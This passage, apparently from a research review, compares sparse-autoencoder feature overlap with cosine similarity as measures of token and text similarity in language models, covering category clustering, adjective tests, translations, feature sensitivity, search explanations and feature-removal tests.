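On average, overlap ties with cosine when the active sets are large and loses by about 0.06 when they are small. All four of its wins come from SAEs with a high L0. Very sparse SAEs may have too few active features to represent the general concepts that members of a category share. That would fit the estimate in *Sparse but Wrong* that most open SAEs have too low an L0. The individual wins deserve less weight than the averages because they are only 0.02 to 0.05, and overlap had six chances per Gemma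 model, one for each set of SAEs, to beat a single cosine score.

Overlap did worse than cosine in the other three models. In GPT-2, its best score was 0.218, against 0.304 for cosine. It scored 0.297 against 0.429 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.289 against 0.311 in Mistral 7B. Part of the gap may come from pooling the features of all of a word's tokens, which gives words with more tokens larger active sets. This limits their overlap with words that have fewer tokens, even if both name birds. Averaging the raw vectors doesn't create this limit.

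Shani and colleagues counted an average of 1.65 tokens per item in the Gemma models they tested and between 2.19 and 2.35 in Llama, GPT-2 and Mistral. So overlap did worse where items have more tokens, as this explanation predicts. But among these three models, Mistral has the most tokens per item and the smallest gap. The SAEs for the three models were also trained differently from Gemma's.

The cosine side of the comparison also has weaknesses, because Bolik and colleagues used plain cosine without centring or standardising the vectors. Either step could have changed the groups, and standardising was the most successful repair in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison with human ratings. Rescaling by the random-pair average would not have changed the groups, because it multiplies all the distances by the same factor.

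Their cosine scores are also much lower than the original ones. For stored word vectors, Bolik and colleagues found AMIs of 0.06 to 0.12, compared with Shani and colleagues' average of about 0.45, although both studies include GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe their result as consistent with the original, but a gap this large needs an explanation. It may be partly due to the switch from k-means, which places the centre of each group at the average of its vectors, to k-medoids. If the new set-up puts cosine at a disadvantage, a better-tuned cosine might score higher than even the less sparse SAEs.

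Overlap scored lower than cosine on the stored vectors in every case, between 0.003 and 0.098. This is a harsh test of overlap because it applies an SAE trained on vectors from inside the network to vectors that no layer has processed.

### Typical and untypical members

Neither measure closely matched people's ratings of how typical an item is of its category. Shani and colleagues ranked the members of each category by the cosine between the item's vector and the vector for the category's name, then correlated that ranking with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT's stored vectors but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. In Bolik and colleagues' study, the correlations for both cosine and overlap were near zero in most categories.

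Absorption can't be the main reason for the failure, because it doesn't change the raw vectors, and raw cosine failed just as badly. It could still lower the overlap in comparisons such as "robin" with "bird", since a feature for robins might carry the direction for birds.

At the same layer, the overlap ranking correlated strongly but imperfectly with the cosine ranking. Overlap therefore reproduced much of the geometry of the raw vectors, which doesn't match people's ratings. This is a problem for the test because a measure of which words a model treats as similar should be faithful to the model. If the model doesn't arrange birds by how typical they are, a faithful measure should disagree with the ratings. Categories make a better test than typicality because the models recover them to a fair degree.

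### Adding an adjective

Bolik and colleagues also ran a test that relies on a simpler judgement. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" comes before it, with features for yellow joining them. They built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting from a bare noun and adding up to five adjectives one at a time. If A₀ is the active set on the bare noun and Aₖ the active set on the same noun after k adjectives, the share of features lost is

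R = |A₀ − Aₖ| / |A₀|

This equals 1 minus the containment of A₀ in Aₖ, so it should be zero if adjectives only add features.

R was typically between 20% and 60%. In deep layers, one adjective removed about half the noun's features, and five removed roughly 20 percentage points more. The paper's subtitle calls this set-level instability. A small change in the text greatly changes the set of features, even though each feature may have a sensible label.

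If the noun gains as many features as it loses, its Jaccard overlap with the bare noun is

Jaccard = (1 − R) / (1 + R)

A loss of 20% gives 0.67, a loss of 50% gives 0.33 and a loss of 60% gives 0.25. At 0.25, "shovel" and "yellow shovel" would share only a quarter of the features active in either.

SAEs can do better than this on artificial data. Bolik and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on vectors built from known, nearly perpendicular concept directions. They compared the set of features active when two concepts were combined with the union of the sets active for each concept alone. The Jaccard overlap was mostly between 0.8 and 1 in a 50-dimensional space, and stayed high with 5,000 concepts in 1,000 dimensions once the SAE was wide enough. However, the concepts occurred independently, so the data had none of the parent and child concepts that cause absorption.

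TopK SAEs can't pass the adjective test even in principle, because they fix the number of active features. If that number is 20 and the adjective activates five new features, five of the original 20 must become inactive, a loss of 25%. But SAEs without a fixed number of active features lost about as many.

Bolik and colleagues considered two explanations for the losses and found both incomplete. One was absorption, which could switch off a general feature when the phrase becomes more specific. But the Gemma SAEs use Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, and their losses followed much the same pattern as those of other SAEs.

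The other explanation is interference, in which the directions of new features happen to lower the scores of old ones. To test it, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of feature directions to the noun's vector. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive amounts produced losses of a similar size, but they didn't reproduce the increase with depth. Each mixture was also a large disturbance, as long as the noun's own vector. If the two were perpendicular, their sum would have a cosine of only 0.71 with the original vector.

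Some of the loss may be correct. The noun follows an article in "This is a shovel" and an adjective in "This is a yellow shovel", so a feature for nouns directly after "a" should switch off in the second sentence, even though the object is still a shovel. This could help explain why the first adjective usually caused the largest loss, since later adjectives don't change the kind of word before the noun.

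Thresholds probably don't explain most of the feature loss, because most active features are well above theirs. At one middle layer of Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model, Karne found that the median active feature was 1.67 times its threshold, so it would have to fall by 40% to switch off. Only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds. Feature losses of 50% therefore suggest that the activation vector itself changed substantially along those features' directions. Bolik and colleagues didn't measure how much the cosine similarity of the raw activations fell, so we can't tell from their test whether it would have been more stable.

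### The same sentence in another script or language

Karne's study controls the relation between texts more tightly. The 300 sentences come from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about 100 each from news, children's educational texts and travel guides. A fixed rule converts Serbian from Cyrillic into Latin letters without losing any information, so the two Serbian versions differ only in script. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian as written, and corrected the rest. The study also pairs each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length.

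Karne compared the sets of active features at the final token in all 62 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model and averaged the Jaccard overlap. The last column of the table shows how many shared features each average implies if both texts have 22 active features, which is about the average at the layer where Karne counted them.

| Texts compared | What differs | Average Jaccard | Features shared out of 22 |
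|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 | 19 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | 17 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 | 15 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 12 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Also meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

Overlap puts these pairs in a sensible order. Changing only the letters has the least effect, and texts that share only their meaning still score three times as high as unrelated ones. Punctuation is unlikely to explain that difference, because the unrelated sentences usually end in a full stop too. The score for shared meaning was highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57, and fell towards the output.

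The paraphrases' score of 0.63 is harder to interpret because Karne compares it only with the maximum of 1. Two unrelated English sentences would also share features for the language and the script, so we can't tell how much of the paraphrases' overlap comes from meaning without the average score for such pairs.

The same Serbian sentences break into more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin script, about 2.3 per word compared with 2.0. Karne found that this difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variance in the overlap between the scripts.

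The order of the pairs also stayed the same under most changes to the method, including SAEs with a higher L0 and a dictionary 16 times as wide, although the wider dictionary gave lower scores. The order was the same in Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and the same broad pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs were trained differently. But the average overlap between Serbian scripts was 0.48 in Llama and 0.73 in the largest Gemma model, so a score of 0.5 means something different in each model and SAE.

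The choice of token mattered more. When Karne took each feature's maximum over the whole sentence, nearly every pair scored close to 1. Averaging over tokens kept the order but gave erratic results from layer to layer. Only the final token clearly separated related pairs from their baselines. Pooling may have done worse because the first token activates the same large set of features in every text, which could dominate any pooled comparison. The good results apply only to the final token, which Karne chose partly because of those results.

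Karne reports no cosine similarity between the raw activation vectors for any of these pairs, so the study doesn't show which measure works better. Distinguishing translations from unrelated sentences is fairly easy, and raw cosine might do it just as well. Raw cosines would also help explain the score of 0.73 for the two Serbian scripts. Almost identical raw vectors would mean that the SAE caused the missing overlap, while substantially different ones would mean that the model represents the two scripts differently.

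### Features that miss the same meaning

In the second half of the study, Karne selected individual features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content rather than spelling, script or language. Language models had written the labels, which came from Neuronpedia, an online directory of features. Karne then counted how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

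| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The features stayed inactive on 77% to 96% of unrelated sentences, so they weren't firing at random.

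The selection method exaggerates the gap between Serbian and the other languages. Every selected feature had already fired on one English and one Russian version, which makes it likely to fire on other versions in those languages. The selection doesn't favour either Serbian script, so the difference between the scripts is better evidence. At layer 53, features failed to fire on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one. The ratio was 1.36 with Gemini's labels, which pick out a somewhat different group of features.

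Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most often in training. Serbian makes up about 0.2% to 0.27% of pages in a large web archive, compared with 40% to 45% for English, and an estimated 70% of Serbian use is in Latin letters. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, although the study didn't vary the training data. If the explanation is right, overlap will tend to understate the similarity of texts in rarer languages and scripts. A more general feature might also fire in place of the missing one. The SAE would then still detect some of the shared content, but the overlap score would not count it.

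Karne also inspected 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other 42%, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain the labelled concept. These cases show that two texts can share a feature whose label describes neither of them, so they aren't failures to detect the labelled concept. Because Karne sampled only misses, the 42% isn't an estimate of how often this happens among all shared features.

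### Close variants of a feature's own examples

Translation is a demanding test, so a feature might be expected to do better on new text in the same language that closely resembles its own examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fire on such text. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated a feature, including its ten strongest examples, and had it write ten similar passages. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of those new passages on which it fires. The method doesn't use the feature's label, so a poor label can't lower the score.

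The main test used an SAE with about a million features for a middle layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model. Most features did well. But among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. So a feature can be easy to label from the passages that activate it and still fail to fire on many similar passages.

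Some of the new passages may have failed to activate the feature because they were poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 of the failed passages without revealing where they came from. The raters judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, close to the 83% for other real examples. However, the raters saw only the text, so some failures could still reflect differences in the model's activation vectors.

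Sensitivity limits the overlap between texts that mean the same thing. If two such texts have the same number of active features, and each feature active on the first has a 90% chance of firing on the second, their Jaccard overlap is about 0.82. At 50%, it is about 0.33. Karne's average of 0.63 for English paraphrases corresponds to a chance of about 77%. The content features he selected fired more often, on 85% to 93% of the English paraphrases. This suggests that features that work across languages are more reliable than the rest, although his selection method favours this result.

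Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, in Gemma 2 SAEs with 65,000 to a million features and across seven types of SAE. This is another reason, besides feature splitting, to expect less overlap between similar texts in a wide dictionary.

The researchers' scores are probably too favourable to SAEs as a whole. They excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and features that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened. This removed 79% of features at the largest width, leaving those that fire more often and respond reliably to short passages.

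All these tests use ordinary text. Someone trying to mislead the shared-feature measure may be able to change a text's active features while barely changing its meaning.

### Neighbouring tokens

Neighbouring tokens can be different words with the same topic, such as "central" and "bank" in an article about interest rates. An ordinary SAE processes each activation vector separately, and many of its features respond to a single token, so the two words may share few features despite their common context.

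*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes the training to address this. It divides the dictionary into high-level features, which should capture topic and context, and low-level features, which can change from token to token. An extra loss term makes the high-level codes of adjacent tokens more similar and those of tokens from different texts less similar. If the term only rewarded similarity between adjacent tokens, the SAE could satisfy it by giving every token the same high-level code. The term does not apply to the low-level features, which capture whatever the high-level ones leave out. One variation pairs each token with a random earlier token from the same text instead of the one just before it.

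The high-level part of the dictionary can be much smaller than the rest. In its version of a temporal SAE, *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reserves 13,107 features for that part, a fifth of the dictionary.

Dividing the features allows the two kinds of similarity to be scored separately. Suppose every token has 8 high-level and 12 low-level features active. Two neighbouring words might share 7 high-level features and 1 low-level feature, while two uses of the same word in unrelated articles might share 1 high-level feature and 7 low-level ones.

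| Pair | High-level Jaccard | Low-level Jaccard | Jaccard over all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring words in one article | 7/9 = 0.78 | 1/23 = 0.04 | 8/32 = 0.25 |
| Same word in unrelated articles | 1/15 = 0.07 | 7/17 = 0.41 | 8/32 = 0.25 |

A single overlap score is the same for both pairs, but the separate scores show that one pair shares a context and the other shares a word.

High overlap between neighbouring tokens in a temporal SAE can't validate the measure, because the training directly rewards that overlap. The training also pushes apart the codes of different texts, even when they cover the same subject, so two articles about interest rates could get less similar high-level codes than they should. Pairs of tokens from separate articles on one topic would be a better test, since the training never rewards the SAE for making them similar.

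## Do shared features explain why two tokens are similar?

Bolik and colleagues tried feature overlap because they hoped it would be more interpretable than cosine similarity. "Interpretable" could mean that people can understand the list of shared features, that the list accounts for the score (the two tokens would score lower without those features), or that the list reflects what the model uses when it processes the tokens. A list may meet one of these criteria but not the others, so each needs its own test.

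A researcher can test whether a list is readable by giving someone a feature's label and some new texts, and asking which texts activate the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend including near misses. For a feature labelled "loans", a passage about gifts of money is a better test than one about football.

A researcher can test whether the list of shared features accounts for the similarity score by removing a shared feature from one token and recomputing the score. Tokens A and B from the earlier example have a code cosine of 0.86 and share two features, f1 (strong in both) and f2 (weak in both). Removing f1 from A lowers the score to 0.07, but removing f2 lowers it only to 0.84, so f2 explains almost none of the similarity even though it is on the list.

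To test whether the model uses a shared feature, a researcher has to remove it while the model runs and check whether the predictions change. A feature can dominate the similarity score even if removing it has little effect on the predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel found this pattern when they removed the coordinates that dominate cosines in GPT-2's last layer.

### Explaining search results

Most attempts to explain similarity through features compare whole texts. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, and a search system can rank documents by the cosine between their vectors and the query's. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on the embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts from astrophysics and computer science. GPT-4o labelled each feature using the five abstracts that activated it most and some that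 didn't activate it. A smaller model used the label to predict whether the feature would fire on other abstracts. The median correlation between the model's confidence and whether the feature fired was 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science, depending on the SAE.

They also tested whether changing features could alter search results in the ways their labels suggest. For 50 queries in each field, they switched off one active feature, switched on an unrelated one and searched again. A language model compared the old and new results and picked the changed features from five options. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the model's accuracy was about 20% higher than when another model had rewritten the query in words. But the test used only features whose labels had already predicted their activity very well, and it didn't explain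 the score of any particular query and document.

*Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains individual scores. Its main experiments use e5-large, an embedding model for search, and a TopK SAE with up to 256 active features per text. Each explanation lists features that the query and document share, each with a label of one to eight words.

The features shared under an ordinary SAE often explained the similarity only vaguely. For a question about Marx's theory of profit and a passage about surplus value, the shared features were labeled "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". For two problems about circles, the only shared feature was labeled "Step-by-step guides for technical tasks". These labels are easy to read, but they would fit many other pairs of texts.

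To get more specific features, Cai and colleagues had a language model write a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers for each training document. They then trained three small networks to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's own embedding. A feature now counts as shared if it is active in the query and in at least one of the document's four embeddings. For the Marx passage, the new list includes "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution". These features describe the passage better, but that alone doesn't show that they explain its score, because both are inactive in the document's original embedding, the only one used to calculate the score.

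Cai and colleagues therefore tested the features on the original embedding. If v is the document's embedding, c the decoder bias and Π the projection onto the space spanned by the chosen features' directions, they computed

erased: v − Π(v − c)

retained: c + Π(v − c)

They left the query unchanged and recalculated the cosine. The projection uses everything in v along those directions, so even a feature with a value of zero can affect the result. On all seven text collections, removing the chosen directions lowered the average score, and keeping only those directions raised it. Both effects were larger than with the ordinary SAE. Features active in the document but not shared with the query had the opposite effect.

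These changes are in the expected direction. In the example with tokens A and B, keeping only f1 and f2 in A raises the cosine from 0.86 to 0.92 because it removes everything that A has and B lacks. The comparison with the ordinary SAE is more informative, but it didn't treat the two methods quite equally. Cai and colleagues used the same number of features for both methods on each pair, but they chose the strongest from Xetrieval's list and used every shared feature from the ordinary SAE, including weak ones. Some of Xetrieval's advantage may come from this selection.

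The study also doesn't show that features explain a cosine better than other methods. Other researchers have attributed such scores to interactions between words, or translated each embedding into a list of vocabulary items. Cai and colleagues mention these methods but compare Xetrieval only with other SAEs. They compare it with the dense embeddings on search quality. Including the query's similarity to the three extra document embeddings raised e5-large's average score for its top ten results from 61.5 to 64.2 out of 100. This is evidence that the extra embeddings are useful, but little evidence that the explanations are good.

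### Comparing texts by their features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use SAE features as the embedding of a text. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features, and record the highest value each feature reaches on any token. To group texts, they keep only whether each feature fired and compute the Jaccard overlap between every pair of texts. To explain a group, they find the features that fire more often inside it than outside, then have a language model describe the group from the top five features and some typical texts.

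A researcher can choose which kind of similarity to measure by comparing only the relevant features. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems using only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". One group used words such as "First" and "Then", another used connectives such as "so" and "since", and a third went straight to the calculations. Dense embeddings grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or time, as did a dense model instructed to group them by reasoning style.

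To test the groups, a language model assigned each solution to a group using only the written descriptions. It chose the correct group for 75%, 55% and 73% of the solutions in the three feature-based groups, and for 42%, 94% and 98% of those in the dense groups. The dense groups were easier to recognise on average, but they didn't separate the solutions by reasoning style. On chatbot conversations and The Pile, feature-based groups were about as recognisable as dense ones, although the results varied more from group to group.

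Features can also match a query to text that shows the behavior described, rather than text that discusses it. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", the features returned a text that kept repeating itself, while dense embeddings returned a text about such loops.

However, having a language model read the texts directly can work just as well. Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on differences they already knew. They compared film descriptions of one genre with other film descriptions, and chatbot replies rewritten in a new tone with the originals. They scored how closely each method's results matched the real difference, from 0 to 1. The top five features averaged 0.75 for genre and 0.80 for tone. A language model that read both sets of texts and described the main difference scored 0.90 for genre and 0.78 for tone.

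Jiang and colleagues point out that SAEs aren't trained to represent similarity. If an SAE has many features for sadness and few for surprise, feature overlap may separate kinds of sadness more clearly than it separates sadness from surprise. When they used all the features to group film descriptions, one group consisted of descriptions that began with "A" or "An", which is a readable explanation but one that few people looking for similar films would want.

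### From texts to tokens

The calculations in these studies work for any two vectors, so a researcher could also list, erase and retain the features that two tokens share. The results are harder to apply to tokens. Taking each feature's highest value over a text discards where the feature fired, so two articles can share a feature for loans even if loans are central to one and mentioned only in passing in the other. Single tokens don't have this problem, but their features may concern grammar, position or the next word, and labels for these may be harder to understand than labels for a document's topic.

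Developers train embedding models so that the cosine between two vectors is useful, and search systems rank documents by it. Features that account for the cosine therefore account for the search system's output. A language model, however, never computes the cosine between two tokens from different texts. Researchers compute it, and a feature could account for most of it without affecting anything the model does.

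### How a readable list can mislead

A list of shared features can be filled with common ones that explain little about why two tokens are similar, since unrelated texts often share them too. For example, the label "Detailed explanations of concepts" can be correct for both texts but give almost no information about why this document ranked above another. Jiang and colleagues compared features inside and outside a group, and a similar comparison could improve the list for a pair of tokens. The list could start with the features that similar-looking but less closely matched pairs don't share.

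Another problem is that a label written from texts that strongly activate a feature may not fit a token on which the feature fires weakly. O'Neill and colleagues wrote their labels from the five strongest examples, and Xetrieval also uses strongly activating texts. Jiang and colleagues instead used ten random examples that activated each feature and ten that didn't, which should give a better picture of its ordinary behaviour, but they still rewrote many labels before using them. Search results improved when the texts used for the new labels resembled the texts being searched.

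Shared features explain why two tokens are similar only if each feature's label fits both tokens. If a label fits 80% of the tokens that activate its feature, and errors on the two tokens are independent, it fits both 64% of the time. Of ten shared features, about six would have labels that describe both tokens. Karne checked cases by hand and found features that fired on sentences without the labelled concept, which suggests that such errors are a real concern.

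High scores on tests of feature labels don't show that shared features explain why two tokens are similar either. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a study in which SAEs trained on randomised language models received similar average interpretability scores to SAEs trained on real ones in several settings. A list of shared features can therefore be readable even when the model has learned nothing. The list can also be incomplete, because feature absorption can hide concepts that both tokens have.

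### Removing shared features from the model

Suppose two tokens share a feature labelled "money". To test whether the model uses it, a researcher can subtract the feature's value times its decoder direction from each activation vector:

h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

This keeps the reconstruction error in the vector. If the researcher replaced the whole vector with an edited reconstruction, the error would disappear too, and that alone might change the predictions.

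The model then continues from the edited vectors, and the researcher compares its predictions with the original ones. If the feature makes the model treat the tokens alike, words such as "loan" and "deposit" should become less likely after both tokens, and the predictions for the two tokens should become less similar. If the predictions change for only one token, the shared feature matters only for that token. The researcher should also remove unshared features of similar strength, since removing anything large may disturb the model.

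Some agreement between the two changes is automatic, especially in the last layers, where a decoder direction feeds almost directly into the model's output and so makes the same words more or less likely after either token. The size of the change therefore matters, and so does whether it makes the two sets of predictions less alike.

Neither Xetrieval nor Jiang and colleagues' toolkit includes this test. The closest results concern single features. Liu and Deng (2026, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*) used the models' weights to look for features that favour a coherent set of output words. Averaged across layers, about 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met their criteria, which depend on cut-offs they chose.

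They then removed 100 such features per layer from the larger Gemma model and from Llama 3.1 8B, each on the text that activated it most. The score of the feature's favoured word changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing other features of similar size that fired at the same position changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13. A drop of 0.8 cuts a word's odds against an unaffected word by more than half. So some features clearly affect what the model predicts, but two features that look equally strong in a code can have very different effects.

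The other features may still have effects. Liu and Deng identified features that affect which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. In each set of tests, removing features that direct attention from their own token changed the relevant attention pattern by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing matched features. For features that attract attention from later tokens, the ratio was between 9 and 37. A shared feature may therefore affect predictions later in the text without changing the next word, so a test on pairs should measure those later predictions too.

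Even a well-controlled removal can mislead. If the model has a second route to the same prediction, removing a feature it uses may change nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which an edit changes the answer through a route that is normally dormant. Such an edit doesn't show how the model reached its original answer. It is therefore risky to call a shared feature the cause of a similarity after a single test.

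### The case for explaining cosine directly

Nearest neighbours can help explain why two tokens' raw activations have a high cosine similarity. If two uses of "bank" both have neighbours such as "lender" and "credit", they are probably similar because of finance. This method needs no SAE and shows real examples instead of labels. But the neighbours may have several things in common, and the reader has to guess which one matters. The neighbours are also chosen by cosine, so a rogue dimension could fill the list with tokens that share only a position or punctuation.

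Another way is to train a probe for a concept such as money. If u is the probe's direction, with length one, and x and y are the centred activation vectors, the concept's share of their similarity is

share = (x · u)(y · u) / (x · y)

Suppose both vectors have length 10 and their cosine is 0.6, so their dot product is 60. If their components along the money direction are 6 and 5, that direction contributes 30, or half the similarity. The accuracy of this share depends on how well the direction represents money. A probe's direction can include parts that cancel out the influence of other concepts, and these would distort the share.

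Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe on raw activations when the concept is chosen in advance. They note that classifiers using SAE features looked less impressive when compared with stronger classifiers on raw activations. Directions from raw activations can also work better for changing a model's behaviour. In one benchmark they discuss, on controlling the language of a model's answers, these directions scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE.

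A researcher can also measure similarity by cosine and use features to explain the score, splitting the dot product into shared-feature terms, cross terms and error. Xetrieval does something similar, explaining an ordinary cosine between dense embeddings.

| Method | What it tells the researcher about one pair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List of shared features | Which labelled features fire on both tokens | Common features, poor labels and missing concepts |
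| Cosine split into feature terms | How much each pair of features adds, and how much is left unexplained | Many small terms that are hard to read |
| Nearest neighbours | Real examples of what lies close to both tokens | Several explanations can fit the same examples |
| Probe for a chosen concept | Whether both tokens have the concept, and roughly how much it adds to the score | Needs labelled examples and can't suggest a new concept |
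| Removing a feature or probe direction | Whether the model's predictions depend on it | Backup routes and unnatural activation vectors |

The best method depends on the claim. To show that two tokens both concern money, a good probe provides more direct evidence than a feature whose label mentions money. To show that money explains most of their similarity, a researcher also needs to measure its share of the similarity score. Claims about how the model treats the tokens require a removal test. Shared features are most useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, because they can notice money in the list of features before thinking to train a probe for it.
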